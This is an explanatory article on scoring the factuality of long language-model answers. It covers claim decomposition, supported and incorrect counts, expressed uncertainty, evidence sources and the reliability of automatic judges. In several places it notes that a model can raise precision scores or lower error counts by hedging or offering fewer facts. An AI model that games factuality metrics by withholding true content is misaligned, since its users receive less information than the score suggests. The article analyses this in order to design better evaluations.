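# Scoring the factuality of long answers from language models: accuracy, expressed uncertainty and the count of incorrect claims

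## The three numbers and what each one measures

A large language model asked for a biography or an account of a disease usually writes several paragraphs, and some of what it writes is false. Researchers call the false part hallucination, meaning fluent, confident text with no basis in fact. Factuality evaluation measures how much of it a model produces. This is fairly simple for short questions, because each has one right answer and a grader can compare the model's reply with an answer key.

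Even on short factual questions, grading answers only as right or not right loses information. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of such questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so o4-mini looks slightly better if only right answers count. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%. A wrong answer is much more likely to mislead someone than "I don't know", so a grader needs at least three outcomes: right, wrong and declined.

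A long answer can contain all three at once, often within a few lines.

### Breaking the answer into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A single true-or-false grade for a whole answer is too coarse for such text. Of two sample biographies in the paper, one has two thirds of its facts right and the other a tenth, yet both would score zero. A middle grade of "partly supported" doesn't help much, since annotators tend to disagree about when it applies.

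A long answer can be scored by splitting it into atomic claims (also called "atomic facts"), which are short, self-contained statements that each carry one piece of information. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model writes that Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris, is a renowned flutist. That sentence contains at least three claims: a birth year, a birthplace and an instrument. The birthplace is right, but the year should be 1955 and the instrument should be the cello. Grading the claims separately shows which ones are correct, which a single grade for the sentence can't do.

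*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the same measure, restates the method's assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there. In other settings, the assumption of equal weight needs the most attention, because a wrong launch year and a wrong dose in an answer about a medicine each count as one error.

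### S, N and U

An evaluator, usually a language model, splits the answer into separate claims and checks whether the answer states each one firmly and, if so, whether the evidence supports it. This gives three counts: firm claims that the evidence supports, firm claims that it doesn't support, and claims that the answer doesn't state firmly.

S is the number of supported claims, which the answer states firmly and the evidence backs. N is the number of incorrect claims, which the answer states firmly and the evidence refutes. Many pipelines also count a firm claim as incorrect if the evidence doesn't back it. U is the number of uncertain claims, where the answer expresses doubt or ignorance, such as "I am not sure when she founded the company".

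Papers differ on whether N includes claims that the source merely fails to back. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a claim as incorrect only if outside knowledge refutes it. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses a single "not supported" class for everything the source doesn't back. Under *FactCorrector*'s rule, a true but obscure claim can count toward N because the search found nothing about it, a problem that Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* So N is better read as the number of errors as far as the checker could tell.

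U measures the doubt expressed in the answer, which is easy to confuse with the checker's doubt. In one of its tests of GPT-5, OpenAI had a grading model mark each claim as true, false or unsure. "Unsure" there means that the grader couldn't tell whether the claim was true, even if the answer stated it with complete confidence.

The three measures follow directly from the counts:

Factual accuracy: FA = S / (S + N)

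Uncertainty-expressed rate = U / (S + N + U)

Incorrect-claim count = N per answer, averaged over all answers

FA, which many papers call factual precision, is the share of an answer's firm claims that are correct. The uncertainty-expressed rate is the share of all claims that are expressions of doubt. The incorrect-claim count is the number of incorrect claims in a typical answer. Unlike the other two, it is not a percentage, so it tends to grow as answers get longer.

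The method of averaging can change FA a good deal. FActScore calculates the share of correct claims in each answer and then averages the shares. An evaluator can also pool the claims from all the answers and calculate a single share. If one answer makes a single claim, which is right, and another makes twenty, of which ten are right, averaging the shares gives 75% and pooling the claims gives 52%. Both methods are valid, but scores from one can't be compared with scores from the other.

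When an answer makes no firm claims, FA is zero divided by zero, so scorers need a rule for such answers. Min and colleagues leave out answers in which the model declines to respond. Amatya and colleagues score an answer with no claims as zero. They also tried leaving such answers out for a model whose training had pushed it toward one-word answers, and its precision on one set of instructions rose from 10% to 78%, even though its answers were the same.

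### One example through all three

In an invented example, a user asks a model for a biography. Answer A makes 20 firm claims, of which 16 are supported and 4 are incorrect. The user then repeats the request and tells the model to express any uncertainty. Answer B covers the same 20 points, with 12 supported claims, 2 incorrect ones and 6 uncertain ones.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims (S) | 16 | 12 |
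| Incorrect claims (N) | 4 | 2 |
| Uncertain claims (U) | 0 | 6 |
| Factual accuracy | 16/20 = 80% | 12/14 = 86% |
| Uncertainty-expressed rate | 0/20 = 0% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Incorrect-claim count | 4 | 2 |

Answer B has higher accuracy than answer A and half as many errors, but both came from the same model, which did not change between the two requests. B expresses uncertainty about six points that A stated firmly. Of those six, A had four right and two wrong.

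FA went up because its denominator excludes uncertain claims. Without the six hedged points, 16/20 becomes 12/14. If the denominator included them, B would score 12/20, or 60%, and would look much worse than A.

Hedging raises FA when the error rate among the claims a model hedges is higher than the error rate among all its original firm claims. In the example, 2 of the 6 hedged claims were wrong (33%), against 4 of the original 20 (20%), so FA rises even though the model hedged two correct claims for every incorrect one. Hedging at random would leave FA unchanged on average, so a model needs to do only somewhat better than random to raise it. Turning firm claims into uncertain ones can never raise the incorrect-claim count, N, and a model that hedged every claim would get a perfect score of zero.

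A reader who plans to act on the firm claims may well prefer B, because its 14 are more reliable than A's 20. The model also expressed uncertainty, to some extent, where its claims were weaker, which is useful. But B tells the reader four fewer true things, and neither FA nor the count of incorrect claims reflects that loss. The uncertainty-expressed rate gives some warning, since a reader who sees 86% next to a rate of 30% knows that the 86% covers only part of the answer.

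A different pipeline could score answer B quite differently. The original FActScore labels had no separate category for hedges. In a sample of unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a system that answers with the help of a search engine, Min and colleagues list a remark that little information is available about a man named Zamfir Arbore. The annotators had marked it "not supported", the same label they gave to a wrong date. If a pipeline treated all six of B's hedges this way, B would have an FA of 60% and eight errors. It therefore helps to check how hedges were scored in each paper before comparing FA figures.

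### Where the measures came from

The supported share (FA) was the first of the three measures. FActScore made it the standard in 2023, with scores from human annotators of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, and later work mostly kept the formula. Min and colleagues noted that it measures precision and not recall, so a model can raise its score by abstaining too often or offering fewer facts. Later in 2023, Tian and colleagues reported the average numbers of correct and incorrect facts alongside the percentage. LoGU (Long-form Generation with Uncertainty), which appeared in October 2024 and was presented at ACL 2025, added two measures, the quality of expressed uncertainty and the number of incorrect claims (#Incor). Yang and colleagues included the count because a ratio of correct to incorrect facts doesn't give the absolute number of errors, and a model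 with many errors is unreliable whatever its ratio.

AI companies use a slightly different set of measures. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one major error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on newer models, again reports a claim-level rate and a response-level rate, but the latter counts answers with any factual error. Neither rate measures how often the models express doubt.

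### Two measures of uncertainty that are easy to confuse

The uncertainty measure in LoGU is not the uncertainty-expressed rate. It is uncertain accuracy (UA): of the claims on which an answer expresses doubt, the share that concern things the model really does not know. The rate measures how often a model expresses doubt, and UA measures whether the doubt is in the right place. (Finding out what a model "really" knows takes a separate test, in which the evaluator puts each doubtful point to it as a short question.)

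The hedging rate and UA can move in opposite directions. Suppose the model behind answers A and B knows 16 of the 20 points. If it hedges only one of the four points it doesn't know, its rate is 5% and its UA is 100%. If it hedges everything, its rate is 100% and its UA is 20%. In answer B, the rate is 30% and the UA is 2/6, or 33%. The two numbers are close by coincidence, and coincidences like this lead people to treat them as one measure.

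*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to LoGU, also computes a third measure, the "unknown to uncertain rate", which is the share of the things a model doesn't know on which it expresses doubt. Answer B hedges two of the model's four unknown points, so it scores 50%. People loosely describe all three measures as how well a model expresses uncertainty, so the only safe way to tell them apart is by their denominators: all claims for the uncertainty-expressed rate, hedged claims for UA, and unknown points for the measure in *UNCLE*.

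LoGU's main results include UA but not the uncertainty-expressed rate, which readers can calculate from the average numbers of correct, incorrect and uncertain claims in the paper.

### When the numbers disagree

In the invented example, B does better on both FA and the error count, but in real comparisons the two measures can rank models differently. Tian and colleagues tested several ways of making Llama-2, an open model from Meta, more accurate in biographies. A version with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 12.19 correct facts and 5.19 incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 70.1%. A version with inference-time intervention, a technique that nudges the model's internal activations while it writes, averaged 18.50 correct and 5.75 incorrect, for 76.0%. The second version has higher accuracy but a slightly worse error count, because its answers contain more facts overall.

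The response-level rate can also rank models differently from the share of incorrect claims. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 tests, the reasoning model o3 has errors in 12.7% of its claims and GPT-4o in 12.9%, but 22.0% of o3's answers contain a major error, against 20.6% for GPT-4o. These gaps are small and may be noise.

Companies now face the same trade-off between saying more and making fewer errors when they compare a model with its predecessor. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Whether that makes it the worse model depends on how heavily errors should count against correct answers, which can't be determined from the counts. The choice between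 A and B depends on the same judgment. If admitted doubt earns nothing, A wins by 12 points to 10 when each error cancels one correct claim, but B wins by 6 to 4 when each error cancels three.

Anyone who runs or judges a factuality evaluation needs to decide which number to trust when the three conflict, and how to combine them into a score that a model can't raise just by saying less.

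## Splitting an answer into claims and checking them

A pipeline produces S and N, and changing the pipeline can change both even when the answers stay the same. Most pipelines have five steps. A language model extracts claims from the answer, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and drops those that are uncheckable or irrelevant to the question. A search then finds evidence, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each claim.

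Three pipelines set the pattern for later work. FActScore checks every fact in a biography against Wikipedia. In *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 38 topics with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which searches Google for evidence. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both pipelines treat everything in an answer as checkable, and built VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure.

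### The five steps

FActScore extracts claims by giving a model one sentence at a time, with some worked examples, and prompting it to list the independent facts. In the original human evaluation, InstructGPT drafted the lists and annotators corrected them. SAFE uses almost the same prompt. VeriScore extracts claims that each describe a single event or state, with any times, places and other details a reader needs to identify it, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. When Song and colleagues ran it on answers from GPT-4, it extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 from short stories.

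A claim taken out of its paragraph often no longer identifies its subject. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore extracts "His notable film credits include The Game". The pronoun does no harm in FActScore, because the checker uses only Flaherty's Wikipedia article, but it makes the claim useless as a Google query. SAFE therefore calls the model again for each claim to replace vague references with names. VeriScore gives the extractor each sentence together with the user's question, up to three earlier sentences and one later one, so the extractor can include the names without a second call.

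Dropping only the irrelevant claims is hard. SAFE uses a model to judge whether each claim is relevant to the question. When Song and colleagues tried this check on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For example, it removed a castle's construction dates from an answer about castles. VeriScore has no relevance check, so a true claim about another subject earns credit (a later section covers the padding this encourages).

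FActScore's human annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, and the published scores match the label counts only if irrelevant facts stay in the denominator. For PerplexityAI, Min and colleagues report 64.9% supported, 11.1% not supported and 14.8% irrelevant, with abstentions making up the rest. These figures give the published score of 71.5%, which would rise to about 85% if the irrelevant facts were left out.

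The pipelines also gather evidence differently. FActScore's automatic version retrieves passages from Wikipedia. SAFE sends Google a series of queries for each fact and reasons over the results. VeriScore uses the claim itself as a single query and reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results, without opening the pages.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | Every fact | Every fact | Verifiable claims only |
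| Makes claims stand alone | No | Yes, with an extra call per claim | Yes, by reading the sentence in context |
| Relevance check | By human annotators only | By a model | None |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Several Google queries per fact | One Google query per claim |
| Final labels | Supported, not supported | Supported, not supported | Supported, unsupported |

Song and colleagues asked three raters to compare claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE for 120 texts. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. But Song and colleagues had asked them to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce, and had run SAFE without its relevance check. The result shows that VeriScore extracts the kind of claim it is meant to, but not whether its final scores are more accurate.

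### Refuted or merely unsupported

VeriScore initially distinguished claims that the evidence refutes from claims that it fails to confirm. It labeled a claim supported if the evidence backed every part of it, contradicted if the evidence went against some part, and inconclusive otherwise.

Human annotators applied these labels to 320 claims from model answers. They found 176 supported (55%), 9 contradicted (3%) and 135 inconclusive (42%). Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" group.

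On these figures, N under VeriScore includes fifteen unconfirmed claims for every refuted one. If unconfirmed claims count as errors, the 320 claims give an N of 144 and an accuracy of 55%. If the evaluator leaves them out and counts only refuted claims as errors, N is 9 and accuracy is 95%. The definition of N is therefore the first thing to look up in a paper that reports it.

The inconclusive claims seem to be mostly hard to check, rather than mostly true or mostly false. Song and colleagues took 15 of them and looked beyond the search snippets. Two were too vague to verify, such as a story about an unnamed group of archaeologists finding Roman weapons. The full web page confirmed one. For the other twelve, more searching found only one weak contradiction. Many such claims connect two things that no single source mentions together. One was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals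 before the Meiji era, and no search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers.

In biographies, a claim's absence from the source is better evidence that the claim is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" facts and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another 7 counted as errors because the article didn't mention something it should have mentioned if it were true. One of these was that the actress Julia Faye had a role in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. The inference seems fair there, since neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. It is weaker for another of the 7, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, which an encyclopedia could easily leave out. The remaining 10 were a mixture of subjective statements, annotators' mistakes and oddities.

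An evaluator can label false claims separately from unverified ones. *FactCorrector*, which scores precision with a single "not supported" class, uses three labels when it decides what to correct. It estimates the probability that each claim is true from the passages that support or contradict it. It labels claims above one half true, those below false, and those at exactly one half unverified. In its worked example, an answer with five claims has two true, two false and one unverified, so N, the count of incorrect claims, is 2 or 3 depending on whether unverified claims are included. But when Song and colleagues tried a three-way prompt in 2024, the models labelled claims less accurately than with two labels. Current models may well do better.

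### How finely to split

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and biology in 1911. The only mistake is "biology", which should be "chemistry".

A coarse splitter might return two claims, one about her birth and one about her prizes. Separating the prizes gives three claims. A fine splitter might return six: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won a Nobel Prize in physics, she won it in 1903, she won a Nobel Prize in biology, and she won the biology prize in 1911.

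| | Two claims | Three claims | Six claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims (S) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Incorrect claims (N) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Factual accuracy | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two claims to three raises accuracy, because the physics prize is no longer in the same claim as the mistake. Going from three to six doesn't change accuracy but doubles N, because the model's one mistake now appears in two claims.

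In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models and ran the same biographies through several splitters. A coarse splitter, borrowed from an earlier dataset called WiCE, produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography. Their own splitter, which follows Bertrand Russell's idea of an atomic fact and limits each claim to one property of a thing or one relation between two things, produced 43.5. The average FActScore was 33.0% with both splitters.

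A third of 20 claims and a third of 43 leave very different numbers of errors: roughly 14 per biography with the coarse splitter and 29 with the fine one. (These are estimates, partly because the published scores include a penalty for short answers.)

Comparing error counts from different splitters can reverse the ranking of two models. By the same rough arithmetic, GPT-4's biographies contain about 16 errors each with the coarse splitter and 38 with the fine one, while InstructGPT's contain about 10 and 22. GPT-4 has more errors with either splitter because its biographies are about twice as long. But a reader who took the 16 for GPT-4 from one paper and the 22 for InstructGPT from another would conclude that GPT-4 makes fewer errors. Error counts are comparable only when they come from the same pipeline with the same settings.

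A splitter's mistakes can also affect the accuracy score. Wanner and colleagues tested another splitter, which works from a grammatical analysis of each sentence. It produced 33.2 claims per biography, almost the same as the 32.6 from FActScore's own splitter, but the average score was 24.1% instead of 35.3%. About 14% of its claims didn't follow from the original sentence. From a mention of civil rights, for example, it produced the claim that rights are civil. Wikipedia is unlikely to confirm such a claim, and the pipeline then counts it as an error by the model under test, even though the model never wrote it.

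A splitter can also omit claims. Wanner and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. If the splitter returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", the answer scores 100% because the two errors, "French" and "food critic", are never checked.

Invented claims are the easier problem to fix. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against the sentence it came from before checking it against the world, and discarding any the sentence doesn't support. The filter helps only partly. It raised the score under the grammatical splitter to 27.6%, still about ten points below the score under FActScore's splitter after the same filter. *DecMetrics* (2025) offers separate scores for the splitting step, including one for whether the claims together cover everything in the original text.

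Researchers disagree about how finely to split an answer. Wanner and colleagues favour the finest splitter that stays faithful to the text, because small claims show exactly where an error is. Song and colleagues think SAFE already splits too much. It extracted four overlapping claims from one sentence about a house where Napoleon lived, starting with "Longwood House is a place", and each counts toward the score. Song and colleagues also point out that some statements can't be divided without losing their meaning. If a model writes that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation, a checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether one contributed to the other.

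There is a good case for splitting an answer into small claims when the goal is to find and correct errors. But overlap between claims is a problem when counting errors, because it gives some mistakes more weight than others for reasons that don't matter to a reader. Removing near-duplicate claims before counting would help with both purposes.

### True claims that mislead together

A paragraph can be false even though every claim in it is true, and claim-by-claim checking misses this altogether. The Chuck Norris example is a mild case.

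Checking claims separately can miss errors when two people share a name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) describe a biography by Llama-13b-chat which states that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure. Wikipedia supports both claims, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it merges two men into one.

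To measure the problem, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They gave models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. Their modified score, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia entry that best fits the group, and checks the whole group against that entry alone. One paragraph about "John Hemming" combined three men, and its score fell from 100% to 71% under D-FActScore. In a human evaluation of biographies from three models, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore where the models had mixed people up. ChatGPT kept people apart much better than the four open models that Chiang and Lee tested.

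The order of events can also mislead. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from summaries of books and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, shuffled them, and wrote a smooth new story that kept every event true but followed the shuffled order. In one example, a man's violence came before a break-up, but the new story puts it after the woman's outing with someone else, so she seems to have provoked it.

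The test measures whether an evaluator scores the honest summary above the misleading one, using AUC-ROC, where guessing gets 50 and a perfect evaluator gets 100. FActScore got 50.45. The best existing evaluator, GPT-4o-mini given the whole text at once, got 64.23. Zheng and colleagues then built a scorer that checks the order of events as well as individual facts, and it beat the existing claim-based methods by over 8%.

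The test's design makes FActScore's result almost inevitable, since shuffling true events leaves nearly the same list of claims to check. Zheng and colleagues also produced the misleading stories on purpose, so the test doesn't show how often models write such things unprompted. The mixed-up biographies are more worrying in practice, because ordinary requests produced them. In both cases N can be zero for an answer that would leave a reader badly misinformed, and splitting the answer more carefully won't change that. To catch such answers, an evaluator needs a separate check of the whole answer.

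### How reliable the labels are

Automatic checking looked very good in its first large comparison with human labels. Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on 16,011 facts from the FActScore biographies, and it agreed with the human annotators on 72.0% of them. According to the abstract of *Long-form factuality in large language models*, SAFE had the better label in 76 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements and cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

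If that 76% held for all the disagreements, SAFE would have been right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of the facts, and the reverse on at most 7%. That is impressive, but some of the disagreements probably come from different evidence rather than better judgment, because FActScore's annotators worked from Wikipedia while SAFE searched the web. The sample of 100 also doesn't measure how often SAFE and the annotators were both wrong.

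An automatic checker can also get the overall score right while getting many individual claims wrong. Min and colleagues judged their automatic FActScore by how closely it matched the human score for each model as a whole, which lets mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. As a judge, ChatGPT labeled individual facts more accurately than a smaller LLaMA model did. But it mostly erred by accepting facts that the annotators had rejected, so it scored ChatGPT's biographies at 65.1% when the human score was 58.3%. The LLaMA judge, combined with a statistical check, scored them at 58.7%.

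The same LLaMA combination scored PerplexityAI's biographies at 61.6%, about ten points below the human figure of 71.5%. A judge's mistakes that cancel out on one model's answers may not cancel out on another's, so an evaluator who validates a judge on one model's answers should check it again on the others.

In the most thorough recent audit, Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to compare an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five versions of it given extra training for factuality, and then tested VeriScore itself.

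Two scoring runs on the same responses extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Some of the extracted items weren't really claims. From an answer about the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported. In another biography, it counted the claim "was a community leader" twice.

Changing the evidence had a much larger effect. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims with the same judge, but gave it passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. For the models that wrote full-length answers, precision fell by about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. For the original Llama model, the average number of supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5, so N rose from about 16 to about 22 with no change to the answers.

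The ranking changed too. Two of the specially trained versions scored slightly below the original model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, and for one of them the improvement was statistically significant. A paper using either source alone could have reported its ranking in good faith. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice of evidence affects scores more than the training method does.

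The choice of judge also affects the grades, at least for short answers. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest differences between models remained, which suggests that only large differences are fairly reliable.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled for web support, so the task isn't easy for people either. On the 203 claims where they gave the same label, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. That figure doesn't measure VeriScore's general accuracy, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the calculation excludes claims on which the annotators disagreed.

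Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. S is therefore a fairly trustworthy count of the claims that the evidence supports, but N is too high. In this sample, the search results supported about a third of the claims that the judge had rejected.

The 65% doesn't measure how many true claims end up in N because the search found nothing about them. The annotators worked only from the retrieved evidence, and the audit counted "cannot tell" as unsupported. If a claim was true but the search results didn't show that it was, the annotators and VeriScore would both have rejected it, and the audit would have counted VeriScore's verdict as correct.

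The original Llama model averaged 12.0 supported and 15.6 unsupported claims per biography. If the audit's percentages held for all of these, correcting for the first effect alone would lower N from 15.6 to roughly 10.5 and raise the share of supported claims from 43% to 62%. The true number of false statements is probably lower still.

An inflated N distorts a comparison less if it is inflated equally for every model, but it may not be. A model that writes about obscure details will have more true claims that a search can't confirm than one that sticks to well-known facts. The best protection is to check a sample of each model's rejected claims by hand, looking beyond the evidence the pipeline retrieved.

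## Labelling expressed uncertainty and testing whether it is well placed

Whether a sentence adds to U depends on a rule that the evaluator chooses, and published rules differ. An evaluator can correct an inflated N by checking each claim against the facts by hand, but there is no comparable fact to check for an expression of doubt.

### Bare admissions, hedged statements and vague remarks

Suppose a model writes about a woman born in 1976. It might admit uncertainty without giving a date ("I am not sure when she was born"), hedge a claim that a checker can test ("She was probably born in 1974"), or make a vague remark that doesn't identify the missing details ("Details of her early life are unclear"). An evaluator can label each sentence as uncertain, score it as a firm claim, or drop it.

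| Sentence | Labelled uncertain | Scored as a firm claim | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure when she was born" | U rises by 1 | N rises by 1, since no source will back it | No change |
| "She was probably born in 1974" | U rises by 1 | S rises by 1 if the year is right, N if it is wrong | No change |
| "Details of her early life are unclear" | U rises by 1 | Usually N rises by 1, but S does if a source also calls her early life obscure | No change |

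If the rest of the answer contains 10 supported claims and 2 incorrect ones, the way these three sentences are labelled can change its scores a lot. Labelling them all as uncertain gives 83% accuracy, a 20% uncertainty-expressed rate and 2 errors. Scoring them all as firm claims gives 67% accuracy, a 0% rate and 5 errors, because 1974 is wrong and a checker would probably reject the other two. Dropping them also gives 83% accuracy and 2 errors, but the rate is 0%, so the model appears never to have hedged.

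Researchers disagree most about how to label hedged statements. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count both refusals and low-confidence answers, such as "I am not sure but maybe", as expressed uncertainty. In UNCLE, the benchmark that followed LoGU, Yang and colleagues similarly instruct the judge to label a point uncertain if the answer expresses any doubt about it, so "probably 1974" counts toward U even when 1974 is right. By contrast, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, code "I think" and "might" as hedges but group "likely" with plain statements.

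Hedges such as "possibly" and "almost certainly" don't correspond to fixed levels of confidence, so a cut-off that counts weaker hedges as doubt and stronger ones as firm claims would fall at different levels of confidence in different tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged this confidence for each hedge phrase. For GPT-5, the average for a phrase differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.11 on the same dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.26 on other datasets.

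Vague expressions of doubt need their own rule because they are easy to produce and nobody can test them. In LoGU, Yang and colleagues found that models that were only instructed to express doubt tended to write things like "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life". Models with special training more often named the missing fact, such as a birth date. The specific version tells a reader much more because it shows which fact to look up. LoGU's measure of uncertain accuracy excludes vague remarks. GPT-4o decides which remarks are too vague, and Yang and colleagues list this filter among the paper's unsettled points.

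A less detailed statement isn't always vague in this sense. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes that a model replace an uncertain detail with a less specific statement it is more confident in, such as "She was born in the 1970s." This statement expresses no doubt, a checker can confirm it, and it belongs in S.

Two more cases need a decision in advance. First, an answer may state something and then express doubt about it. A LoGU example gives the birth of Aegon the Conqueror, a fictional king, as 27 BC and adds in the same sentence that the model isn't sure exactly when it happened. A splitter could turn this into one firm claim and one uncertain claim about the same date. Second, a splitter may drop the hedge. It might split "I think she was born in 1974 and studied in Leeds" into "She was born in 1974" and "She studied in Leeds", so the judge needs the original sentence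 as well as each claim.

Under a reasonable rule, the evaluator would count bare admissions of not knowing and hedged statements as uncertain, report how often the hedged content was right, tally vague remarks separately from U, and give each point only one label. Other rules are defensible, and the choice between them matters less than whether the evaluator writes the rule down with examples before labelling starts and publishes it with the scores.

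In Sadi and colleagues' study, two raters labelled the hedging in the same answers without sharing a clear reading of the rule, and their agreement was only moderate at first (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). After they reread the definitions and labelled the answers again, they agreed on all 359. They agreed well on correctness from the start, but that agreement couldn't reveal an error they shared, which was marking many replies that only asked for clarification as wrong answers. An audit moved 247 replies out of the right and wrong groups and into abstentions.

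### Why the rate needs a second number

An evaluator also has to test whether the doubt is well placed, because a model could reach an uncertainty-expressed rate of 20% by hedging exactly the claims it would get wrong or by adding "I'm not sure" to every fifth claim.

Hedged statements are easy to test because they still make a claim that can be checked. If claims marked "probably" are wrong much more often than firm ones, the hedges are informative.

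It is harder to test whether uncertainty is well placed when a model says only that it doesn't know something. If it writes that it doesn't know a birth date, there is no date to check, so the evaluator has to find out whether the model could have given the right one. Uncertain accuracy (UA) depends on this test.

In LoGU, Yang and colleagues turn each expressed doubt into a short question. A doubt about when a company was founded becomes "When was the company founded?" They then ask the same model that question by itself, and count the doubt as well placed if the answer is wrong and misplaced if it is correct. UA is the share of doubts that are well placed. An early version of their trained model expressed a misplaced doubt when it wrote that it wasn't sure when Aegon was born, although the original model had given the year correctly.

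UNCLE uses a stricter standard for ignorance. Yang and colleagues ask the model each short question five times, at a sampling temperature of 1 so that its answers can vary. They class the point as unknown to the model only if all five answers are wrong.

Whether a model gets one attempt or five makes a big difference for facts it gets right only some of the time. Suppose a model gives the right date in 30% of its attempts. A test with one attempt would class the date as unknown 70% of the time. Five attempts would all fail only 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), so UNCLE would usually class the date as known and mark any doubt about it as misplaced. That seems too harsh, since someone with a 30% chance of being right has good reason to hedge. UA figures from the two papers therefore aren't comparable, and UNCLE's will tend to be lower for the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues suggest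 adding a "maybe known" class. Publishing the number of right answers out of five would be simpler and would let readers choose their own cut-off.

UA is also hard to interpret without a baseline, the share of points the model doesn't know, and papers often leave that share out. If a model doesn't know 40% of the points it covers and hedges at random, its UA will be about 40%. The same score would be respectable for a model that knows 90% of the points, because random hedging would give it a UA of about 10%.

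### What short questions miss

Testing a model with only one wording of a question can underestimate what it is able to answer. Kim and colleagues took short factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. For 62% of the questions, the model gave the right answer at least once. The labels stabilised after about ten paraphrases, at which point they agreed well with labels from a pool of 30.

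Extra paraphrases can only move a question from unknown to known, because one right answer is enough to count it as known. The number of unknown points is therefore an upper bound. But more attempts also produce more lucky guesses, especially when there are few plausible answers. A claim like "I'm not sure whether she won the award" would naturally become a yes-or-no question, and random guessing would get at least one of five attempts right 97% of the time. For such claims, the evaluator should ask an open question instead, such as which awards she won.

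Sampling a model many times can still miss a correct answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activations, that scores candidate answers. For 9% of questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Whether the model "knew" those answers depends partly on what counts as knowing, but someone reading its output would be very unlikely to see them.

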